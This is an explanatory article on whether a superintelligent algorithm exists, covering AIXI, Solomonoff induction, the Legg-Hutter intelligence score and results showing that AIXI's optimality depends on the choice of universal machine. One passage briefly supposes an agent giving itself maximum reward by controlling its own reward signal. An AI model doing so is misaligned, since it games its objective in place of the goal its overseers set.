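# Does a Superintelligent Algorithm Exist? Ideal Agents, Computable Programs and Human-Level Intelligence

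## What would it mean for a superintelligent algorithm to exist?

A superintelligent algorithm would be a computer program that outperforms humans at practically every kind of mental work. Whether one exists is partly a mathematical question, because the set of all possible programs is a definite object and people can prove theorems about what it contains. It is also partly an empirical question, because people have to measure human performance.

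The blogger niplav describes a common picture in which every algorithm in a space of algorithms has a number for its optimization power (roughly, how effectively it steers towards a goal), and some algorithms have vastly more of this power than others. Most of the difficulty is in assigning these numbers. There are several reasonable ways to do it, they rank the same programs differently, and under at least one of them no program beats all the rest. The word "exist" is also ambiguous, because a program can exist in the way that a very large prime number exists, even if no computer could run it and no method would find it. The answer therefore depends on what "better", "human" and "exist" mean.

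### Programs and algorithm space

A program is a finite string of symbols that gives instructions in some programming language. A function is a rule that assigns an output to every input, and it is computable if some program produces the right output for every input in finite time. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described the Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine, called a universal Turing machine, can produce the same output as any other Turing machine when given a description of that machine and its input.

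Ordinary programming languages are universal in the same sense (if one ignores limits on memory), so choosing a universal machine means choosing a language. The choice doesn't affect whether a superintelligent algorithm exists. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt (2015), in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"), imagines a library of all programs written in Lisp, and notes that other languages would work as well because they can simulate one another. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, state that switching universal machines lengthens the shortest program for an object by at most the length of a translator program, and the same translator works for every object.

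Algorithm space is the set of all programs in one such language. It is infinite, since there is no longest program, but we can list its programs by length, and alphabetically within each length, so that each one appears at some finite position. There are too many functions for any list to contain, so most functions have no program. One example is the function that gives, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The ideal agent AIXI, a mathematical model of perfect general intelligence, is also outside algorithm space.

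The list is of limited use. There are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, nearly all of them gibberish, and Turing proved that no program can go down the list and correctly mark every entry that runs forever.

*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) states the Church–Turing thesis as the claim that a person with unlimited resources can compute exactly those functions on the natural numbers that some Turing machine can compute. The thesis is about following rules with pencil and paper. Some arguments for a superintelligent program depend on the further claim that a program could reproduce everything a brain does.

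### Agents, environments and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, provides a setting in which a program and a person can both take part and be compared. An agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins, worth one dollar, for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward.

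A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and so is "guess whatever came up last time". A program can carry out a policy, but the definition doesn't require a program, and Legg and Hutter expressly allow the agent to be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. A person and a program can therefore be compared as policies in the same environments.

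The value of a policy in an environment is the expected total reward from following it there. With two fair coins, exactly one head shows half the time, so always guessing one has a value of 50 dollars over 100 rounds, while always guessing two has a value of 25. If each coin instead lands heads with probability p, guessing one wins with probability 2p(1 − p) and guessing two wins with probability p², so two is the better guess when p is greater than 2/3.

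If the game never ends, the total reward may be infinite, so we need a convention to keep it finite. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, multiply rewards by discount factors with a finite sum and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The relative weight of early and late rewards can determine which agent scores higher. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. A second agent explores for 80 rounds, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the totals are about 90 for the first agent and 36 for the second. The second agent catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that.

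### Four senses of "better"

A value belongs to one policy in one environment. General intelligence concerns many environments at once, and Legg and Hutter's informal definition is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of them. (*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats this as one candidate definition among several.) There are at least four ways to get from a long column of values to a verdict:

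- Strict dominance: one policy does at least as well as another in every environment of a class, and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter call a policy Pareto optimal when no other policy strictly dominates it.
- Average superiority: one policy has the higher value when environments are averaged with stated weights. The weights are unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and, as Legg and Hutter point out, nobody can weight infinitely many things equally.
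- Low regret: a policy never falls more than a small, bounded amount behind a rival. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define regret as the expected reward an agent forfeits by not following the best informed policy, but one can measure the shortfall against any other policy as well.
- Superiority on human tasks: a policy does better, by a clear margin, on virtually all tasks people care about.

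These can disagree even in the Two Coins Game. Suppose two policies each play 100 rounds in each of three environments. "Always one" guesses one head every round, while "Copycat" guesses one head in the first round and then guesses the previous round's result. The first environment has two fair coins, the second has two double-headed coins, and the third has one double-headed and one double-tailed coin, so exactly one head always shows.

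| Environment | Always one (expected dollars) | Copycat (expected dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Two fair coins | 50.00 | 37.63 |
| Two double-headed coins | 0.00 | 99.00 |
| One double-headed, one double-tailed | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Average with equal weights | 50.00 | 78.88 |

Neither policy strictly dominates the other, since each wins one row. Copycat is far ahead when the three environments are weighted equally. But if fair coins get 90% of the weight because they are much more common, and the other two environments get 5% each, Always one leads by 50.00 to 43.81. Always one also wins on human tasks if the only coin game people play is the one with ordinary coins.

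Neither policy has low regret. On fair coins, Copycat falls behind Always one by 12.5 cents per round, or about 12 dollars after 100 rounds and 125 after 1,000, and the gap keeps growing. With the double-headed coins, Always one loses a dollar in nearly every round. A third policy, "Tally", has low regret. It starts with one head and then guesses whichever result has come up most often so far. In all three environments, its expected winnings stay within a few dollars of the better of the other two policies, however long the game runs.

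Tally also strictly dominates Copycat over these three environments, because it does better on fair coins and equally well in the other two. But it loses this dominance if we add a fourth environment, in which two heads show for the first 50 rounds and one head for the next 50. There, Copycat adjusts after a single miss and wins 98 dollars, while Tally keeps guessing two to the end and wins 49. The larger the class of environments, the easier it is to find one that removes the dominance.

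Legg and Hutter give a similar example. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Every "Yes" wins the note, so a sensible player soon says "Yes" each time, but on the 13th "Yes" the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "No" in that round and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in taking the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, which is why they score agents on average performance. It would therefore be unreasonable to require a superintelligent program to beat every human in every conceivable environment, because a person who acts foolishly will beat it in any environment that happens to reward foolishness.

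### Human level and superintelligence

Most common definitions of superintelligence rely on superiority at human tasks. In the best known, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as anything that thinks far better than humans in "virtually all domains of interest". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) quotes this definition and adds the term "savant" for a system far superhuman in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. Bostrom's definition deliberately leaves the implementation open, as *AI as IA* (2025) notes, so something other than a program could also satisfy it.

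Under an older definition by the mathematician I. J. Good, a superintelligent machine far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) formalizes this by defining the set of superintelligent machines as the Turing machines whose intelligence far surpasses every human's in every intellectual domain. A superintelligent algorithm exists if and only if this set is not empty.

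No algorithm could meet a definition of superintelligence that required it to far surpass humans at every cognitive task, because people can play some games, such as tic-tac-toe, perfectly. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky fixes this by requiring performance that is either significantly better than that of all humans or optimal. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all" also allows for such exceptions, but less precisely.

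It also matters which humans set the standard. The research group AI Impacts (2022) observes that no single brain demonstrates human-level performance on every task, because no one person can match the best specialist in each field. Only the population as a whole can. A program that equalled the best surgeon, the best lawyer and the best composer would already have a range of abilities that no person has ever had.

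In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a much higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) than for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define an AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while an ASI has to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform this group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

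The definition specifies a date because human performance improves with better tools. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at anything by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. Ten years with 2010 technology wouldn't be enough for that. Genewein and colleagues also allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so the comparison is between one collective and another.

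A program somewhat better than the median person at most office work would pass the lower bar but fall far short of the upper one. Genewein and colleagues place a system with expert-level skill across a broad set of tasks between the two bars, and concede that it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too. An argument that some program outperforms a typical human therefore doesn't show that some program outperforms a whole research field.

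They also loosely relate their two bars to the Legg-Hutter score, an average over all computable environments that gives more weight to the simpler ones. The score measures superiority on average, which can differ from superiority on human tasks. They note that a more specialised learning algorithm may do better on a particular set of benchmarks than the agent with the highest possible score.

### Existence, running cost and findability

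Even once "better" and "human" are defined, three claims remain. The existence claim is that at least one program in algorithm space meets the standard. The feasibility claim is that a physical computer could run such a program quickly and cheaply enough to be useful. The findability claim is that people, or a search process they start, could find such a program with an achievable amount of effort.

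An algorithm can exist even if running it is impractical. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that, with unlimited computation, exhaustive search through all possible continuations solves chess, Go and backgammon. A program that plays perfect chess this way exists, and a student could write it in an afternoon. But no computer could finish calculating the opening move, since there are more possible chess games than atoms in the observable universe.

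Something can exist and still be too hard to find. A hash function, for example, scrambles any input into a short string of fixed length. If somebody has just produced a string this way, a matching input certainly exists, and a computer can check a candidate almost instantly. But working back from the string to a matching input can be intractable. AI Impacts use this example to separate what is possible from what people can bring about on purpose, although they think this obstacle probably doesn't apply to superhuman AI.

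Husfeldt argues that a program far superior to every human brain must exist, but that people may well never come across it. This position makes sense only if these three claims are distinct. Anyone who built such a program and ran it on a real machine would establish all three. A proof that it exists would not show whether anyone had the resources to run it or could find it.

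## Can an ideal general intelligence be defined mathematically?

A perfect chess program is easy to specify because the rules settle which moves are legal and who has won. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that unlimited computing power would make chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature. Nobody has a full set of rules for traffic or for a forest, so even a programmer with an infinitely fast computer would have to define the problem before knowing what to compute.

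In 2000, Hutter introduced AIXI, his proposed definition of an ideal general intelligence. It combines two older theories: sequential decision theory, which identifies the best actions in a known environment, and Solomonoff induction, which predicts data from an unknown source. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the probability distribution that AIXI uses in place of knowledge about its environment.

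### The best agent for a known environment

Suppose we have a complete description of an environment, which gives the probability of each percept (an observation together with a reward) for every possible history and action. Suppose also that the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, its lifetime. A mechanical procedure can then find the best policy.

The procedure starts at the last step. For every history that could lead there, it calculates the expected reward of each action and records the best one. It then moves back one step, where the value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of acting optimally afterwards, based on the values just calculated. It repeats this until it reaches the first step. Computer scientists call this expectimax because it alternates between expectations over what the environment might do and maxima over what the agent might do.

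Hutter assumes finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite lifetime, so the procedure always ends. It can still take a very long time. With only two actions, four percepts and ten steps, there are more than a billion possible histories.

Planning needs no separate mechanism, because the value of an action takes into account all the rewards that can follow from it. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest or climb. Resting gives a small immediate reward, while climbing gives none but lets the agent slide down on the next step for a much larger one. Rewards shrink over time to keep the total finite, but climbing and then sliding still gives about five times as much reward as resting twice. An agent that maximises only its next reward will rest forever, while expectimax chooses to climb if it looks at least two steps ahead.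 Chess requires the same foresight over many more steps if the only reward comes from winning.

None of this is new, and Hutter says that the assumption of a known environment is what makes it so easy.

### Solomonoff induction

An agent in an unknown environment has to learn from experience, and it can't rely on seeing the same situation twice. Hutter imagines an agent with something like a video camera, which exchanges about 65,000 bits with its environment at every step. There are 2^65,536 possible exchanges, but the agent lives for only about four billion steps. It therefore has to generalise, which requires some assumption about what patterns are likely to continue.

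The usual assumption is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 to come next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, then 58 for k = 5. Both rules fit the data, so people who answer 10 are relying on simplicity.

Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, made this principle exact in 1964. In his theory a hypothesis is a program that prints the data, and the shorter the program, the simpler the hypothesis. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A row of a thousand nines has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. No program that prints a typical row of a thousand random digits is much shorter than the row itself.

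Solomonoff's universal prior gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. The weight is the probability of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the same weights, and therefore a preference for simplicity, by treating all long strings of bits as equally likely. If the machine ignores whatever follows the end of a program, a shorter program leaves more bits free to vary, so more strings begin with it.

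The universal probability of some data x is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with x:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the universal machine, p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits and x* means any string that starts with x. The sum leaves out programs that only add useless bits to a shorter one, so that nothing is counted twice. To predict the next bit, we compare the total weight of the programs that continue with 0 against that of the programs that continue with 1. When the bit arrives, we discard the programs that got it wrong.

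This method makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence. Suppose a K-bit program generates the sequence and the predictor always chooses the more probable next bit. That program is never eliminated, so the remaining weight never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. Since the total weight starts at no more than 1, it can halve at most K times. For a 1,000-bit program, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence runs forever.

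Rathmanner and Hutter give a related bound for a predictor that outputs probabilities. The probabilities it assigns to wrong symbols sum to at most K ln 2, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit program. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the underlying inequality in a form that also covers random sources. The universal prior assigns any data a probability greater than 2^(−ℓ) times the probability assigned by any computable rival, where ℓ is the length of a program for the rival.

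If the source involves chance, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities will make errors, so *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* compares Solomonoff's predictor with an informed one. Suppose the source has a complexity of 100 bits and the informed predictor is expected to make 10,000 errors. The bound in Hutter's later paper then implies that Solomonoff's predictor is expected to make at most about 1,800 more, or 18%. By the time the informed predictor's expected errors reach a million, the excess is at most 1.7%. Hutter concludes that this solves sequence prediction in a universal way, if one ignores the amount of computation required.

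The bounds can be loose at first and tighten as data arrives. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a source that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. The initial bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors. After one complete viewing, the predictor only needs the instruction to repeat what it has seen, so the bound on future errors becomes very small.

### The AIXI formula

A predictor only watches, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees next. In AIXI, each hypothesis is therefore a program that reads the agent's actions one at a time and prints a percept after each. The agent applies expectimax to all of these programs at once, weighted by their lengths. With slightly simplified notation, Hutter's formula for the action at step k is:

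$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\bigl(r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=x_1\ldots x_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- k is the current step and m is the last step of the agent's lifetime.
- a_k is the action at step k, and x_k is the percept that follows it. The percept consists of an observation and the reward r_k.
- r_k + ... + r_m is the total reward from now until the end of the lifetime in one possible future.
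- q is a program that could be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that print the percepts x_1 to x_m when they read the actions a_1 to a_m.
- Each Σ over a percept adds up the possibilities for what the environment does next, and each "max" selects the best action at that point. "Arg max" returns the best action itself instead of its value.

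The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum gives the weight of one complete future, and the bracket gives the reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima then work backwards to the present, exactly as in a known environment. To turn the weights into probabilities, we would divide them by the total weight of the programs that fit the past. That total is the same for every action, so leaving out the division doesn't change which action is best.

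AIXI has no separate rule for learning. The actions and percepts before step k are fixed because they have already happened, so AIXI excludes every program that would have printed different percepts. The remaining programs are the same ones that Solomonoff's predictor would keep, with actions added as inputs.

The programs in the formula are deterministic, but mixtures of them can represent any computable probability distribution. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of two doors, one with a cat behind it and one with a dog. Someone who is 60% confident that the cat is behind the first door gives a weight of 0.6 to that deterministic hypothesis and 0.4 to the other.

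### An example with three environments

AIXI considers infinitely many programs, but three are enough to show how it behaves. Suppose their lengths are 2, 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by the total gives 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. In every environment, the agent chooses between actions A and B, and its only observation is the reward.

The last two columns show the total reward over three steps if the agent starts with A or with B and then makes the best use of what it has learned.

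| Environment | Weight | A pays | B pays | Three-step total, starting with A | Three-step total, starting with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit program | 8/13 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3-bit program | 4/13 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 5-bit program | 1/13 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1.82 | 1.89 |

With a lifetime of one step, the agent chooses A, because 0.55 is more than 0.38.

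With a longer lifetime, the agent also has to consider what each action would reveal. If A gives a reward of 0, the agent knows that it is in the 5-bit environment and switches to B. But A will probably give 0.6, which leaves both the 2-bit and the 3-bit program possible. The 2-bit program is then twice as likely as the 3-bit one, so B has an expected reward of only 1/3, and the agent stays with A without ever finding out whether B would have given 1.

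Trying B once shows the agent which action is best. If B gives a reward of 0, the agent is in the 2-bit environment and should choose A from then on. If B gives a reward of 1, the agent can't tell whether it is in the 3-bit or the 5-bit environment, but B is the best action in both.

Starting with B lowers the expected reward on the first step by 0.17, but the information gained raises the expected reward on each later step by 0.12, from 0.63 to 0.75. With a lifetime of two steps, there is only one later step, so the gain doesn't make up for the loss, and starting with A gives the higher expected total reward, 1.18 versus 1.14. With three steps, the agent collects the gain twice, and starting with B is better, at 1.89 versus 1.82.

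AIXI explores without an added bonus for trying new things, because its formula already counts the rewards that better information will bring. Genewein and colleagues note that it explores only when it expects the result to be useful, and stops once it is sufficiently certain. An agent given a bonus for novelty, by contrast, could keep watching random noise forever.

Exploration can still turn out badly. In the 2-bit environment, which has a probability of 62%, the three-step agent earns 1.2 by starting with B when it could have earned 1.8. Starting with B is still the best choice on average, given what the agent knew.

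The agent's choice also depends on the programming language. If another language swapped the lengths of the 2-bit and 3-bit programs, B would have an expected reward of 0.69 on the first step, and the agent would choose B even with a lifetime of one step.

### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter use the same ingredients to measure the intelligence of any agent. As a formula, their weighted average over all computable environments is:

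$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Υ (upsilon) is the score and π is the agent's policy. E is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and V is the policy's value in μ. The formula follows Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence: V measures the achievement of goals, E covers the wide range of environments, and the weights apply Occam's razor.

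Legg and Hutter check the formula by ranking some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also scores low, because it can only play chess, and the formula gives little weight to an environment that complex. A basic learner that records which action has led to the best rewards after each observation ranks above Deep Blue.

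That learner, however, misses the pattern in an environment that rewards an agent only when its action differs from its previous one. An agent that keeps track of its last two steps finds the pattern. These rankings come from reasoning about the formula. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program computes Kolmogorov complexity for every object.

AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction. The score is the reward a policy can expect if its environment is drawn from the universal prior, and AIXI chooses the action that maximises this expected reward after every possible history. No other policy can do better, provided that the score and the agent use the same weights, environments and way of counting rewards. In the three-environment example, the agent reaches 1.89, the highest average possible for any policy over three steps, because it compared all the alternatives.

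AIXI's top rank on Legg and Hutter's intelligence score is weak evidence that AIXI is intelligent, because they derived the score from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. They defend the score by arguing that each part of it formalises something in the definitions of intelligence given by psychologists and other experts, and that it ranks simple agents sensibly. Anyone who rejects the score has no reason to consider AIXI intelligent for maximising it.

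Anyone who accepts the score must also accept that no person can score higher than AIXI, since people count as policies too. To tie with AIXI, a person would have to choose as well as it does in every situation that could affect the average. Legg and Hutter don't know how high a human would score, but they suggest that people may not be far ahead of some learning algorithms on this scale, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

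This result follows from a definition that refers to programs, their lengths and rewards, but not to people. Legg and Hutter call the score "in no way anthropocentric". Superhuman general intelligence can therefore be specified without working out how humans think or listing what they can do. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) still cites the definition as an approach to defining universal artificial general intelligence.

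However, AIXI begins with no experience, so it could easily lose its first game of chess to a trained player. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, and that a fair comparison with a trained AI model requires first giving AIXI the same training data. The same reasoning applies to comparisons with an adult who has decades of experience.

### What the definition assumes

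AIXI requires the environment to be computable, but only in the sense that a program can calculate its probabilities. An environment that tosses coins therefore qualifies, even though no program could list the results in advance. Legg and Hutter argue that no known law of physics breaks this assumption. Quantum computers can be faster than ordinary ones, but they can't compute anything that a Turing machine couldn't compute with enough time. Genewein and colleagues mention a dissenting view from the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. Even if the universe contained such a process, Legg and Hutter expect computable approximations would remain accurate in a huge range of situations.

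The choice of universal machine is harder to defend. Rathmanner and Hutter note that, for any string, however complicated, some universal machine has a one-bit program that prints it. They recommend a "natural" machine without such biases, but concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition. The choice matters more for an agent than for a predictor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad universal prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

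AIXI also needs a reward signal, which leaves part of Hutter's original problem unsolved. We can treat driving as an environment in which camera images are the observations and movements of the wheel and pedals are the actions. AIXI can learn the rules of traffic, but someone has to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as a scratched door, and how much worse an injury is. The formula makes driving in an unknown world a definite problem only once these rewards are set. It also needs a lifetime, or some other way to weigh early rewards against late ones, and Genewein and colleagues say that no choice is uniquely correct for tasks without an end.

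Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rewards don't come from the universe. Pain, for example, comes from a person's own nervous system. But an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. For simplicity, they make this system part of the environment.

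AIXI's formula places the agent outside the world it models. The agent receives percepts and outputs actions, but nothing in the environment can damage or change the calculation that selects those actions. A real computer is a physical object that people can unplug, but AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own calculation is part of the world.

Finally, the definition assumes unlimited computation. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by comparing Solomonoff induction and AIXI with other "gold standards" that are useful even though people can only approximate them. Practical chess programs, for example, approximate an exhaustive search with much smaller ones, and a standard Rubik's cube can be solved from any position in at most 20 moves, although human solvers need many more. But the exhaustive chess search would eventually finish, while no program can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly, however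 long it runs.

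## In what sense is the ideal agent better than every other?

AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, but only because AIXI and the score use the same weights. Hutter looked for guarantees that don't depend on matching weights, and found that they had to be weaker than those for prediction. Solomonoff's predictor makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence. No similar bound holds for an agent that acts, because a single action can be irreversible. Suppose an agent has to walk through one of two doors, which lock behind it. One door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a reward of 0. Whichever door the agent's policy picks, there is a computable environment in which the other door leads to the higher reward.

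Hutter therefore proposed several weaker standards:

- Pareto optimality: no other policy strictly dominates AIXI.
- Balanced Pareto optimality: no other policy has a higher value when environments are averaged with AIXI's own weights. This is equivalent to having the highest Legg-Hutter score.
- Self-optimisation: if some policy learns to act optimally in every environment of a class, then an agent that plans like AIXI over that class will learn to do so too.

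In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that these standards establish little. Every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments, balanced Pareto optimality depends on the choice of universal machine, and the self-optimisation theorem doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

If AIXI strictly dominated a particular person, it would do at least as well as that person in every computable environment and better in at least one. To do better in one, AIXI must act differently from the person after some history that both can reach. Suppose that after this history AIXI presses a left button and the person presses a right one.

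An environment could reproduce the observations and rewards of that history and then wait for the next action. If the agent presses the right button, it gets a reward of 1 at every later step. If it does anything else, it gets 0 forever. AIXI and the person have equal rewards up to that action, but only the person gets any afterwards, so the claim is false.

Although AIXI isn't computable, this environment is, because its program only has to store a finite list of percepts and one action. The argument also works for any other pair of policies. Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments", because every policy has some that keep it from being dominated.

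Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the proof to policies that involve chance. If two policies differ, after some history one gives a certain action a higher probability than the other, and an environment can reward that action. For example, suppose a random policy presses each of two buttons half the time, while another policy always presses the left one. In an environment that rewards the right-hand button, the random policy has an expected reward of 0.5 per step and the other has an expected reward of 0.

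It follows that no program strictly dominates a human, a random policy or a policy of doing nothing over all computable environments. Nor does a human strictly dominate a thermostat. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy.

Considering only simple environments does not help much either, because a buddy environment needs only finitely many internal states. Strict dominance can hold over a class that excludes these environments, as it did between two of the coin-guessing policies until a fourth environment was added.

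This doesn't show that a random policy is as good as AIXI. The person in the proof wins by luck rather than skill. Judging whether one agent is generally better than another requires weighing its wins against its losses, and the proof doesn't establish how many environments favour each side or how much those environments matter.

### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

AIXI weighs environments by the lengths of their programs, which depend on the choice of universal machine. This choice matters little for prediction, since switching machines changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

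The main example is the dogmatic prior. To construct it, we choose any computable policy, however poor. For every ordinary environment, we add a version that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. We then put nearly all the prior's weight on these punishing versions.

Suppose that button A pays 0.3 per step, button B would pay 0.9, and the chosen policy is "always press A". The punishing versions get 99% of the weight. AIXI expects about 0.3 per step from A once it has some experience of it. Values lie between 0 and 1, so if ε is the weight left for the ordinary environments, here 0.01, the value of pressing B satisfies:

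$$V(\text{press B})\;\le\;\varepsilon\cdot 1+(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0\;=\;\varepsilon$$

AIXI therefore presses A. Its experience with A can't change its beliefs about B, because the ordinary and punishing versions give the same results as long as it never presses B. Their relative weights stay at 1 to 99. AIXI will only try B if it comes to expect less than about 0.01 from A, since it then has almost no reward to lose.

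A small change of machine can cause this. With ε at 0.01, any program for the original machine needs at most seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. For Solomonoff's predictor, seven extra bits raise the limit on mistakes by seven. The predictor can correct a bad prior because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, whereas AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes.

With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can do worse than an agent that acts at random. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. The prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while guessing at random would earn an average of 1/2.

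These priors also undermine the Legg-Hutter score as an objective ranking. Leike and Hutter prove three results about it:

- If AIXI uses a suitably bad machine, its score on the original machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.
- If we keep AIXI as it is and change the machine that defines the score, its score can be arbitrarily close to 0 while the best score is close to 1. It is enough to give 99% of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to 0 forever and every other first action leads to 1 forever.
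- Any computable policy, including "do nothing", comes arbitrarily close to the highest score on some machine. On a machine that is dogmatic about doing nothing, AIXI itself does nothing for as long as the rewards matter, so a policy of doing nothing scores almost the same.

If the agent has a fixed lifetime, there is even a machine on which all policies do equally well. Its programs begin with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, and every possible scrambling has equal weight, so on average the agent's choices make no difference. This machine is very contrived, since even its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps.

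Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives a related result. For any single environment μ and any small ε, some machine makes every agent's score satisfy:

$$\tfrac12 V_\mu^\pi\;\le\;\Upsilon(\pi)\;<\;\tfrac12 V_\mu^\pi+\varepsilon$$

The score then depends almost entirely on performance in μ. If μ is chess, for example, Deep Blue could rank above a general learner, reversing the order Legg and Hutter expected.

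Part of the original claim is still true, because for each machine there is an AIXI that no person can outscore when the score uses that machine. But no single agent comes first on every machine, so "AIXI is more intelligent than any human" is incomplete until someone specifies the machine.

### Why AIXI can stop learning too early

Another way to compare agents is to ask whether they eventually learn to act as well as possible. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment of a class:

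$$V_\mu^*(h_t)-V_\mu^\pi(h_t)\to 0$$

Here h_t is the agent's history up to step t, μ is the true environment and V* is the value of the best policy from that point on. This standard doesn't involve the universal machine, so it avoids the problem with the score.

AIXI does not meet this standard. Laurent Orseau proved this in 2010, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the proof. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. A second lever starts a run of zero rewards that lasts for almost all of the future that still matters under the agent's discounting.

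AIXI can't keep pulling the second lever forever. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy accurately, so if it kept pulling that lever, it would come to expect almost nothing each time. But it would also know that it could probably earn 1/2 per step by staying with the first lever, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected value.

Now suppose that the second lever changes after AIXI has stopped trying it, so that pulling it would lead to a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI never finds out, and its value stays 1/2 below the best achievable value forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Unlike the dogmatic prior, it doesn't require an unusual machine, because for every machine there is some computable environment where it happens.

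A person who tried the second lever every few years might do better here. But no deterministic policy, human or otherwise, is asymptotically optimal over all computable environments in the strongest sense, which requires the gap itself to vanish with probability 1. An agent would have to keep exploring forever to notice every possible change, and that exploration would itself lose reward. Hutter's self-optimisation theorem requires a policy that meets this standard, so it doesn't apply to this class.

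### Possible repairs

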